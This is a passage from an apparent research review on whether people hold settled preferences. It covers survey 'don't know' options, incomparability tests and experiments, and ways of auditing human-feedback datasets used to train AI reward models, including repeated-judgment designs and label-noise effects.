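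*Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) tested the advice online with 4,810 Americans. Each person got eight questions on subjects such as abortion, the minimum wage and the estate tax, a federal tax on large inheritances. A randomly selected half could answer "don't know", and everyone could skip a question.

People who could skip questions but had no "don't know" option left only 10 of 19,240 questions unanswered (0.05 percent). The group offered "don't know" left 15 percent unanswered, nearly always by choosing that option. The share was 38.5 percent for the estate tax and 20 percent for capital gains tax, but only about 6 to 13 percent for the other subjects. Permission to skip is therefore a poor substitute for a visible "don't know" option. Later in the survey, some people who had answered "don't know" on the estate tax faced the question again without that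 option. One wrote to complain: "I did not change from not knowing to knowing the answer".

These figures do not show whether "don't know" removes guesses or real views, but the balance of the remaining answers can help. Suppose a share g of people guess by tossing a coin, and a share p of everyone else supports a policy. A survey without a "don't know" option will record support of

(1 − g)p + g/2.

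If the guessers all leave when they can, recorded support moves to p, further from an even split. If the people who leave have the same views as those who stay, recorded support does not change. With p at 70 percent and g at 10 percent, removing the guessers raises support from 68 to 70 percent. The change is small even though everyone who left was guessing, and it would be zero if opinion were evenly divided.

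Across all eight questions, the average change was 1 percentage point in the direction expected if people were guessing, and it could easily have been chance. Among people who got at most one of five factual questions about politics right, the changes were larger on some subjects, at 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill, 7.2 on abortion and 10 on the estate tax. The best informed people's answers hardly changed on these questions. On three other subjects, even the least informed people did not show the expected change.

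Coin tossing probably doesn't explain the whole change on the estate tax. Of the least informed people who gave an opinion when they could say "don't know", 39 percent wanted to keep the tax. Without that option, the figure was 49 percent. Coin tossing alone would produce that change only if about 91 percent of the group were guessing. If half were guessing, the expected change would be 5.5 points. The estimate of 10 points is imprecise enough to allow for a change that small, but some people may also have picked up a cue from the wording, as people did with the imaginary bills.

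Krosnick and colleagues' warning still matters for familiar subjects and well-informed people, where offering a no-view option changes the balance of opinion little. People also say "don't know" for reasons other than ignorance or haste. Elkjær and Wlezien cite Adam Berinsky's finding that some people say it to avoid stating unpopular views on racial integration. These people have a preference, and asking them in private is a better way to learn it than explaining the subject again.

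### Adding $500 to a job offer

A "don't know" option also doesn't separate people who find two options equal from people who cannot rank them. The small-improvement test can do this. Money is easier to use as the improvement than a free glass of wine because the experimenter can choose the amount.

Suppose a woman has two job offers, A in a laboratory and B in a school, and says she favours neither. The laboratory then raises its salary by $500, making its offer A+. If she still favours neither A+ nor B, she was not indifferent between A and B, provided that her preferences are transitive and she read both questions properly.

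Modest inattention can ruin the test when few people have incomparable options. Suppose 1,000 people consider the same two offers, and 650 prefer one of the jobs, 300 are indifferent, and 50 cannot rank them. One in five of the indifferent people overlooks the extra $500 and says "neither" again. One in ten of the people with a preference says "neither" both times to finish the questionnaire faster. The test will then pick out all 50 people who cannot rank the jobs, but also 60 who are indifferent and 65 who have a preference. Only 29 percent of the people it picks out will be unable to rank the jobs.

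Noise causes a similar problem if people have to name a job each time. Suppose someone ranks the jobs equally but makes errors of the kind the Bradley-Terry formula describes. After the improvement, she will choose A+ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−500/s)),

where s is the size of her errors in dollars. If s is $100, she will choose A+ more than 99 percent of the time. If s is $5,000, she will choose it 52.5 percent of the time, and a researcher would need about 4,200 answers to have a 90 percent chance of telling this from a coin toss. Until then she looks like someone for whom $500 makes no difference because the jobs are incomparable.

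Researchers can guard against this by also asking her to choose between A+ and A. Anyone who reads carefully and wants more money should pick A+. Someone who doesn't is too inattentive or error-prone for the main test to be informative. Researchers can also add the $500 to job B on another occasion. An attentive person who is indifferent between the jobs should choose whichever one has the extra money.

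The checks work less well if her errors depend on which jobs she is comparing. She can easily see that A+ pays more than A, but weighing a laboratory against a school is much harder, so she may make no mistakes in the first comparison and many in the second. Some people also treat small differences as no difference when other things vary. Such a person may call A+ and B "equal" as well as A and B, and change her answer only at $2,000. Economists call this intransitive indifference. Testing a range of amounts shows how wide her zone of indecision is, but not whether she is insensitive to small differences or cannot rank the jobs. And if she says "neither" because she knows nothing about her future colleagues, adding $500 to the pay does not give her that information.

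### Giving indecision a price

Economists prefer answers that have consequences, and saying "neither" in a questionnaire has none. Cailloux and Destercke describe a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) to treat two options as incomparable when a person will pay a small price to postpone the decision. If the woman with two job offers is indifferent, or already prefers one of them, she would pay the fee and gain nothing by waiting. The fee therefore serves the same purpose as the small gain for choosing immediately in Danan's experiment.

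A fee also discourages people from postponing just to save effort, although someone in a hurry may still pay to put off thinking. A person might also pay to wait because she lacks facts and expects to learn more about the school. That explanation is weaker in a laboratory experiment with gambles, where the odds and prizes are already on the screen. Even there, a participant may expect her mood or tastes to change before the deadline and want to keep both options open.

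Another approach is to see whether people would rather leave the choice to chance. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people each question several times in a row and told them about the repetition. A large majority still gave different answers to at least some questions. They had no time to forget their earlier answers or change their tastes, so many must have varied their answers deliberately.

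Deliberate variation does not show that preferences are incomplete, because an indifferent person has no reason to avoid it and another person may want to hedge. For example, an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a correct bet on the colour of one ball pays $20. If a share r of the balls is red, a bet on red wins with probability r and a bet on black with probability 1 − r. If a coin toss determines the bet, the probability of winning is

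½r + ½(1 − r) = ½,

whatever r is. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can have a firm preference for the coin.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran experiments to separate incomplete preferences from other explanations of people's choices. In the first, about half of the participants made choices that do not fit complete preferences combined with certainty independence. This is the assumption that if a person prefers one prospect to another, she will still prefer it after both are mixed with the same guaranteed amount in the same proportions. These participants may have had complete preferences and violated only that assumption, so the second experiment used a task for which the two explanations predict different choices.

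About half of the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. In this model, a person ranks one prospect above another only if it is better under every set of odds she takes seriously, with some allowance for how plausible she finds each set. Cettolin and Riedl report that mistakes, intransitive indifference and a tendency to misjudge probabilities do not explain the pattern, and that it also appeared when they varied the prize. In their model, though, the incompleteness comes from uncertainty about the odds, so some of these people might choose easily if they were told the odds.

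### Selecting several options, or none

The payment rules in Gerasimou's gift-card experiment discouraged people from selecting several options carelessly. At the end, a computer picked one of the 50 menus at random. Someone who had selected only some of its options then made a final choice, and lost part of a cash payment if they chose something they had not selected before. Someone who had selected every option kept all the cash but received one of the options at random. On a menu of two, a person with a preference who selected both would have a 50 percent chance of getting the one they liked less.

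In the main analysis, 71 percent of people selected all the options on a screen at least once. With two options on the screen, they took 7.6 seconds on average when they selected both and 5.8 seconds when they selected only one. This counts against the idea that they selected both to save effort, although Gerasimou notes that the extra click also takes time. The rules still do not distinguish indifference from incomparability, since neither gives a person a reason to avoid the random draw.

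*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Gerasimou and co-authors, 2022) compared people who had to choose with people who could defer. Most of those who deferred departed from standard theory mainly by deferring, not by contradicting themselves in the choices they did make. A model in which people have transitive but incomplete preferences, and defer when they can't compare the options, fitted most of them better than the standard model. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because careless people should also contradict themselves when they do choose. The result doesn't rule out that people deferred because they lacked facts about the goods, since such people would also choose consistently when they knew enough and defer when they didn't.

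There was also some evidence that people who had to choose grew more consistent during the experiment, although they received no new information. This fits both Plott's view that people discover their preferences and Slovic's view that they construct them.

### Reporting incomplete preferences directly

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, found a way to let people skip a comparison without a coin toss or a fee. More than 1,300 people compared pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was and $14 if it was not. People could prefer either gamble, call the two equally good, or say they did not know which they preferred.

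Nielsen and Rigotti used each person's rankings to estimate their preferences, predicted which gamble they would choose in a comparison they had never seen, and paid them according to that prediction rather than directly for any of these answers. Careful rankings improve the prediction and random ones make it worse, so someone who does not know what they prefer does better to skip the question. Because skipping does not lead to a coin toss, people also cannot use it to hedge.

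In the main sample, 39 percent of people said at least once that they could not rank two gambles. Those people said so in only about 7 percent of their comparisons, which amounts to about 3 percent of all comparisons in the sample. They took longest over the pairs they said they could not rank, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were skipping to save effort. In a version with more complicated and ambiguous gambles, 76 percent of people reported being unable to rank at least one pair.

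Nielsen and Rigotti also checked whether people didn't know how likely a verb was. About 47 percent of participants were unsure of the probability, and 43 percent of this group skipped at least one comparison because they had no preference, compared with 36 percent of those who felt certain of the probability. They then told new participants the probability, which was one half in one version and one third in another, and the share who reported an incomplete preference stayed the same. Most of the indecision must therefore have come from something else, and Nielsen and Rigotti attribute it to people not knowing how much risk they were willing to take. This is one of the few experiments that supplied the missing fact and found that it made little difference.

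Participants also made the same comparisons in a version where they had to choose. Violations of transitivity were far more common there, and incomparability and indifference could explain about a third of them. Ninety-five percent of participants had at least one pair on which they stated a strict preference in one version and chose the other gamble in the other version. Nielsen and Rigotti treat these reversals as indirect evidence of incomplete preferences that people had not noticed or reported. Only 2 percent of participants showed neither direct nor indirect evidence of incomplete preferences.

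The 95 percent is much weaker evidence than the 39 percent. A person who can rank every pair but answers wrongly one time in 20 will contradict herself on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 percent of pairs. Over 30 pairs, the chance that she does so at least once is 95 percent, even though her preferences are complete. The reversals did tend to occur on the pairs that other people said they could not rank, which suggests a common cause. But that cause could be difficulty, since harder comparisons should produce both more mistakes and more admissions of indecision.

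### Asking how sure people are

Most feedback projects could not pay people according to a prediction, but they could also ask people how certain they are of their answers. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked people to value gambles and then say how certain they were that their stated value was close to what the gamble was really worth to them. People who were less certain changed their valuations less when the odds changed. For instance, as the chance of winning $20 goes from 20 to 80 percent, a confident person might raise her price from $4 to $16, while an uncertain one might raise hers only from $7 to $13.

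Enke and Graeber's question presupposes that the gamble has a definite value to the person, even if the person doesn't know it. Someone with no settled value would probably also report low certainty, so the answer doesn't distinguish an unknown preference from an undefined one. The question still has advantages over a "don't know" option, because it measures degrees of certainty and people can't use it to avoid answering, since they state their confidence afterward.

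Discarding only the answers people are unsure of would still leave many that they might not have given if "don't know" had been an option. In Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, people who gave an opinion then rated how sure they were. Those who could have said "don't know" were surer by 0.2 standard deviations on average, by 0.6 on the estate tax and by only 0.07 on the minimum wage. This makes sense if the least certain people choose "don't know" when they can. But across both groups, 91 percent of answers came from people who were fairly or extremely sure, and even on the estate tax the figure was 79 percent.

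The wording should also say what people are supposed to be sure about. A woman may be quite sure that two jobs are equally good, or quite sure that she can't compare them, and give the same high rating in both cases. Asking "How likely is it that you would give the same answer next month?" lets researchers check the prediction against what people say a month later. If people who say 90 percent repeat their answer only 60 percent of the time, their confidence is a poor guide to whether they have a settled preference.

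### An answer format with four ways not to choose

A questionnaire can collect more useful information by asking in two steps. First, the person picks A, B, "equally good" or "I can't say". Anyone who picks "I can't say" then gives a reason. Together with A and B, this produces four further answers, each with a prediction that researchers can test:

| Answer | Wording on the screen | What should happen if the answer is accurate |
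|---|---|---|
| Equal | I have compared them and they are equally good | A small improvement to either option makes the person choose it |
| Cannot compare | I know enough about both, but I can't rank them | A small improvement usually makes no difference |
| Need more information | I could decide if I knew something else (please say what) | The missing fact usually leads to a choice or to "equal" |
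| Never thought about it | I haven't considered this before | Time to think may lead to a view, which needs a later check |

Of the reasons people can give for having no view, only "cannot compare" directly indicates an undefined preference. Someone who needs more information may have a preference that would emerge with the facts, and someone who has never thought about the question may form one in a minute. Researchers should let people tick several reasons, because someone can be new to a question and also lack facts about it.

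Declining should take about as long as choosing, or tired people will decline just to finish sooner, and the pay should be the same for both. After someone declines, researchers can still ask which option they would pick if they had to, and store that answer separately. The results can then be compared with older forced-choice data without counting a reluctant guess as a preference. Developers can also use people's reasons for declining as labels if they later train a model to recognise when a preference is missing.

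Ordinary people may not keep the four answers apart, as Wang argued about incomparability and indifference. *Middle alternatives revisited*, a study based on two British surveys from 2008, gives good reason for this worry. In the first survey, interviewers asked 3,113 people one question each, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Whenever someone chose the "neither" answer in the middle of the scale, the interviewer asked what it meant. Only 16, 13 and 25 percent, depending on the question, said they had an opinion "right in the middle", while a clear majority said they had no opinion at all.

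Putting "don't know" on the card in the second survey increased "don't know" answers about the European Commission by 7 points, but it left the number of "neither" answers unchanged, including those that really meant "no opinion". People who said they were interested in the subject were more likely to hide a lack of opinion by answering "neither", probably because they felt they ought to have an opinion. An evaluator whose job is to judge responses might feel the same pressure.

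The study also shows a way to avoid the problem. Most people could say what they had meant when the interviewer set out the alternatives in plain words. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants also used "equally good" and "I don't know" in different ways. But the British questions were about obscure subjects, on which most people who chose the middle could truthfully say they had no opinion, and the American gambles were unusually simple. Neither result shows that people can distinguish "cannot compare" from "need more information" when judging, say, two long answers to a medical question.

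A pilot could find out by including some questions whose right answers the researchers already know. Two job offers with identical terms in a different order should get "equal". If one offer leaves out the salary, many people should ask for it. An imaginary policy should get "never thought about it", "need more information" or both. With 200 people per question, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points at most. Asking about imaginary policies involves some deception. When people said they had not heard of the bill, Sturgis and Smith's interviewers told them it did not exist. The interviewers did not tell people who had given an opinion, to spare them embarrassment.

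No question is certain to make everyone find the options incomparable, so the pilot has to check "cannot compare" answers against what people do next. Suppose that after a small improvement to one option, 80 percent of the people who said "equal" choose it, as do 60 percent of those who said "cannot compare". Researchers would need about 110 people in each group for a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. If people say "cannot compare" as rarely as they did with Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles, collecting 110 such answers would take nearly 3,700 comparisons. Supplying missing facts should also help people who asked for information more than people who said they already knew enough. Most people should give the same reason when asked again some weeks later, unless they have learned or thought about the subject since.

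The pilot also has to measure how many people decline even though they have a preference. Researchers can return to people who declined, ask them to choose between the same options in several equivalent wordings on different days, and count how many pick the same option nearly every time. If most do, Krosnick and colleagues' objection applies and the format makes declining too easy. If their choices vary but their reasons for declining don't predict how they respond to a small improvement in one option or to learning a missing fact, researchers should merge the reasons into a single "I can't say" and use follow-up questions to find the cause.

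## Checking human-feedback data for missing preferences

In most feedback datasets, each person judges each pair of responses only once, in one order and with one wording. Nobody has a chance to contradict themselves, so the data cannot show whether anyone's preferences are settled. A few datasets contain repeated judgments, some by accident, and researchers have recently used these to check whether people are consistent in the kind of judgments that developers train on.

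### Similar prompts with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored similar material twice. One of their datasets, PRISM, comes from 1,500 people in 75 countries who wrote prompts to AI models and scored the responses. Participants placed each response on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the resulting score from 1 to 100, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study by Kirk, Liu and colleagues. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100.

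Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings, and called two scores inconsistent if they came from the same person and differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent). They sort people's answers into four types. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are familiar from survey research and psychology. Measurement artifacts come from faults in the process, such as a confusing scale or a response that the person didn't read. Genuine preferences are real views, although they may not have fully settled.

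Both percentages include pairs that people had good reason to score differently. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, and in the other 71 the person may have noticed a real difference. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected four of those pairs to get different scores. For example, one request asked how a school records pupils' grades, while its partner asked more broadly what personal details the school keeps. The counts in their appendix imply that in 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the person scored the more harmful request higher, as the researchers expected. That leaves at most 134 contradictions, or 20 percent of the 673 cases.

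Ghafouri and colleagues also say that a typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on more than half of their similar pairs. This is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20 percent unless a few very consistent people supplied most of the pairs. The figure may come from a wider pool of 43,933 pairs, for which the appendix reports a rate of 55 percent. That pool probably includes different responses to the same prompt. People compared up to four responses at the start of each conversation, and it isn't inconsistent to like one and dislike another.

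The three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test. A person's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. The share was 24 percent for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0. But the first request was about ignoring alarms to "rapidly increase reactivity", and the second was about maximising "reactor power output". A reader could read the first as sabotage and the second as reckless engineering. The first also scored 15 points higher on average, so many people seem to have reacted to the same difference. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

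### Sorting the conflicting scores into types

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues selected the PRISM cases where one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. There were 44 of these, with an average gap of 35 points. The researchers then assigned each case to one of the four types:

| Content of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine preference |
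|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and other generic remarks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

In the best-known case, one person rated a model's routine offer of help in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers could not imagine a preference that would produce those scores, so they classed them as a non-attitude. Another person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. One reply that merely repeated the user's question got scores of 47 and 1, and the researchers concluded that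 the person had not read it properly the first time.

The table's apparent pattern, in which people lack preferences about greetings and construct them about politics, follows largely from the method. The researchers chose the type by judging the kind of content, whether the response was good, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. The scores barely distinguish the two largest groups, since the average gap was 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could look identical in the data. Nobody asked the people who gave the scores, and the person who typed "Hello" may have been pleased with the greeting once and tired of it later.

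It is also unclear how much time passed between the scores. According to Kirk and colleagues, after the first turn of a conversation people saw two responses at a time from the same model, which generated them with some randomness. A short prompt could easily lead to the same response twice. Some of the repeated prompts, such as "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", belong in the middle of a conversation, and few people would type them word for word on two occasions, so the two copies probably appeared side by side. If they did, the gap between their scores doesn't show that the person's view changed over time. The person may have thought the task required a winner and lowered one score. The greeting is stronger evidence, because no single turn showed three responses from one model.

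The 25 non-attitudes are 57 percent of the conflicting scores, but that is weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are among all scores. Ghafouri and colleagues did not classify the cases where people gave identical responses similar scores, or report how many there were. The 25 would be a quarter of all identical repeats if there were 100 in total, and 5 percent if there were 500. Some of the consistent scores may also come from people who had no preference and happened to give similar numbers twice.

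### Filtering out inconsistent people

Ghafouri and colleagues also wanted to know whether inconsistency affects the verdicts that developers draw from the data. They gave each PluriHarms participant an inconsistency ratio for each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / expected variance in a random set of the person's scores.

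A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. People with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than people above it. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

This ratio is calculated without asking anyone the same question twice. A person who finds one privacy request harmless and another appalling will have a high ratio for privacy, even if they would give the same scores every time.

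People who score everything near the top of the scale are also a problem. Someone whose scores all lie between 86 and 100 can never be inconsistent under the 15-point rule, even if they pick numbers at random. The ratio partly corrects for this because it compares people with their own usual variation, so the random scorer would get a ratio near 1. But suppose a person scores the five prompts in each of three themes 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the five prompts in a fourth theme 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A stricter person agrees about which prompts are worse but adds 40 points to every score, up to the limit of 100. All 15 prompts in the first three themes then score 100 and have no variance. The stricter person's average ratio is 0.17, while the first person's is 0.27. Strict people can therefore look more consistent just because their scores are capped at 100, which could explain part of the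 13-point difference.

The evidence for the changed verdicts is also weak. According to the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five people per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of people, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They do not explain how these counts lead to 18.6 percent. When people divide almost evenly on a prompt, drawing a different five may change the verdict whichever half they come from. And because the filter removes fewer strict people than lenient ones, a developer who used it would change whose standards the model learns.

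In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, about half of the variation in the ratio was between themes and only about a tenth was between people. This does fit Converse's finding that different people lack opinions on different issues. Age, education and politics hardly predicted the ratio. Screening out a few bad raters would therefore miss most of the problem.

### Choices that people do not recognise

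Researchers have also tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice to them. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces, asked which they preferred, and sometimes secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one before asking for reasons. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

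Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs from a public feedback dataset. After some choices, they saw one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. In four of the 20 comparisons, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Workers missed 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91 percent, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

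These people may have had a preference even though they didn't object to the swap. They had read two unfamiliar texts once, and the page no longer showed them together. Some may have trusted the page more than their memory, or noticed the swap and kept quiet so that they could finish the task. Nine people who hadn't objected to any of the swaps described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

The written justifications show that many people remembered something about their choice:

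| What the justification said | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The person had not chosen this response | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

One person, for example, praised a response for going into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of the original choice but not of the text on the screen. Among the 111 missed swaps with specific reasons, 62 percent of the reasons fit the original choice. AI models first sorted these justifications, and Wu reports a manual check of the results.

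Remembering a reason doesn't prove that the person had a settled preference either. They might have made up the reason while choosing, and might have made up a different one the next day. The 42 justifications that fit the swapped response are equally ambiguous, since a person can prefer one response and still find something good to say about the other. To find out whether people had settled preferences, Wu would have had to show them both responses again later and see which they chose, a retest Wu lists as future work. The retest should use pairs that were never swapped, because earlier choice-blindness studies found that people's later choices sometimes shifted toward what they had been told they chose.

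A missed swap also does not put a wrong label into a normal feedback dataset, because the platform records the choice before anyone can misreport it. Wu therefore ran a separate experiment on wrong labels.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu took about 160,000 recorded choices, reversed some of them, and trained two small reward models on the result. The experiment shows what would happen to a reward model if a given share of its labels were wrong, but it does not measure how often people give arbitrary answers.

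For the smaller model, the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses fell by half when 16 percent of labels were wrong, and for the larger model it fell by half at 33 percent. This is roughly what one would expect, because each wrong label cancels a right one. If a share s of labels is wrong, about 1 − 2s of the original signal remains, which is half when s is 25 percent.

The usual measure of a reward model's quality, the share of new choices it predicts correctly, was a poor indicator of reversed labels. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20 percent, and 4.5 points with 30 percent. Wu then had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model pick the best. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, as judged by a reward model trained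 on the unaltered labels. The damaged models still gave their picks higher scores when they had more responses to choose from, so developers who watched only those scores would have thought the system was improving.

The damage was worse when Wu reversed labels on pairs that a reward model found hard to separate. People are probably also least sure about those pairs. But reversing a label makes it wrong only if there was a right one. If 30 percent of answers are random guesses by people who do have preferences, half of those guesses will be right by luck, so only 15 percent of labels will be wrong. If those people have no preference, none of their labels are wrong in this sense. The reward model may still learn whatever influenced their arbitrary answers, such as the length of a response. Even when half the labels were reversed, which left no information about people's choices, the smaller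 model tended to score longer responses higher.

### Changing decisions about kidney patients

Planned repeats give clearer evidence than accidental ones. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, including the number of child dependents, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions within two weeks, and the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the feature order and patient positions randomised.

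On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. The rate was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and higher when the features were evenly balanced.

Someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from their most common answer 34 percent of the time over six showings and 38 percent over ten. These rates are below 50 percent because the most common answer is whichever one came up more. The 20 percent on the harder comparisons is therefore more than half of what guessing would produce. As with Converse's interviews, this result fits both a mixture of people who guess and people who never waver, and a population in which everyone has a preference and misreports it about a fifth of the time.

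A person with complete preferences who makes ordinary errors will change their answers most often on close cases, so more frequent changes on harder cases do not show whether preferences are missing.

Keswani and colleagues tried to separate changed reasoning from noise. From each session's answers, they estimated how much weight a person gave to each feature. They then checked how often the weights from two different sessions led to the same predictions on 10,000 new comparisons. Dividing people at the median on both measures gave four groups:

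| | Similar predictions across sessions | Different predictions across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers to repeated cases | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers to repeated cases | 55 people | 153 people |

People in the bottom left may have kept the same priorities and found the repeated cases close. Those in the bottom right may have changed their priorities, but noise can produce the same result, because estimates from 60 erratic answers will differ between sessions even if the person's priorities do not. The group sizes don't show how common instability is, since splitting at the median always puts about half of people on each side.

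Timing helps distinguish the explanations. If a person's answers vary only because of noise, their later answers should be as hard to predict after ten days as after one. For the 153 people in the bottom right, prediction errors grew with time in three out of four tests, which suggests that some of them had changed how they decided. Other people came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered most to them or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can rarely tell from choices alone which explanation is right for a particular person, and need to ask people for their reasons.

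### Real preferences that are hard to recover

An audit can also make people's preferences look undefined when they are only unknown. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM ratings from 1,396 people to see how much each person's scores depended on response features such as length and formatting.

People differed in lasting ways, most clearly on length. On the study's scale, longer responses raised scores by 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of people prefer shorter responses. To check whether chance could produce such differences, Chen and colleagues simulated people who did not differ. The test statistic never exceeded 8 in the simulations but was 103 in the real data. A method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the result for length.

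Yet the researchers could hardly tell who had which taste. When they randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's tastes from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Correlations this low can occur even if people have stable tastes. When Chen and colleagues simulated people with stable tastes of the estimated size, the correlations were just as low, at most 0.044. The median participant had only six conversations, so each half contained about three. If three conversations give a correlation of 0.044, it would take about 65 to reach 0.5 and about 260 to reach 0.8, assuming that tastes stay the same and the conversations are similar.

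Knowing about the individual therefore helped little with prediction. A model that treated everyone alike ranked two responses correctly 65.8 percent of the time. The most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average person added 1.11. When 530 PRISM participants returned after two years, Kirk and colleagues similarly found that models trained on each person's own ratings did only slightly better with those people than a model trained on everyone's.

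Asking more questions is the right response here, and asking directly may save time. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Even someone with a stable taste for short answers may be unable to rank some pairs of responses, especially when the shorter one is worse in some other way.

How strongly people prefer a response may also help predict whether they will choose it again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68 percent of the time overall, 74 percent (34 of 46) when they had first called it "much better", and 59 percent (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, a difference this large could easily arise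 by chance.

Even the slight preferences were probably not random. People could also answer "about the same", and did so in 18 percent of the study's main comparisons. Someone who answered at random, but chose "about the same" that often, would favour the same response again only about 41 percent of the time. The researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" answers, which reduced noise but also removed real preferences that were weak.

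### A minimum audit

Developers who are still collecting feedback can include the repeated items that existing datasets lack. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and adding reworded versions for more important datasets. The earlier results on repeated interviews suggest collecting four answers to the same question, because four can distinguish explanations that two or three cannot.

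Suppose 100 people each judge 600 pairs of responses. Before anyone answers, the developers pick 20 pairs at random for each person, covering easy and hard cases and different subjects. Each person sees these pairs four times:

- once in the original form
- once as an exact repeat
- once with the two responses in the opposite positions
- once with the question in different but equivalent words.

The four versions should appear in random order, over at least two sessions a week or more apart. People should be able to answer "equally good" or "I can't say" and give a reason. Each person also gets five pairs of identical responses, which a careful person should rate "equally good". The audit adds 65 judgments per person, or 11 percent. At the 50 cents per judgment that Ghafouri and colleagues use in their example, it would add $3,250 to a cost of $30,000.

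With 2,000 sets of answers, the developers can estimate the agreement rate on exact repeats to within about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person supplies 20 sets. For a subject with 400 sets, the margin is about 4 points. Ghafouri and colleagues' view that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to judge one person's reliability seems optimistic, because someone whose answers agree 80 percent of the time may well match on anywhere from 13 to 19 of 20 repeats. Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who guesses on every question, since a guesser would match on 15 or more only 2 percent of the time.

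The exact repeats provide the baseline for reading the other versions. If 15 percent of answers change on an exact repeat, 17 percent change when the wording does, and 30 percent change when the responses trade places, then position matters and the wording probably doesn't. If neither matters, the developers can treat the four answers as four repeats and check how many people split two and two. Several patterns then point to different next steps:

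| Pattern | What it may mean | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A person gives the same answer all four times | A defined preference, a remembered answer, or a simple rule such as picking the longer response | Repeat a few pairs after a longer gap and vary the length |
| The answer follows the position on the screen | No settled preference, or no careful reading | Check the identical pairs and the time taken |
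| The answer follows the wording | A constructed preference, or wordings that are not equivalent | Ask people what they took each question to mean |
| Answers vary on hard pairs but not on easy ones | A small real difference, indifference or incomparability | Improve one response slightly and ask again |
| Answers vary even when one response is clearly worse | Inattention or a confusing task | Fix the instructions and repeat the audit |
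| A person switches once and then stays with the new answer | A change of mind, or chance | Ask again in a later session |
| Each person is consistent but people disagree | Two camps | Keep the groups separate when analysing the answers |

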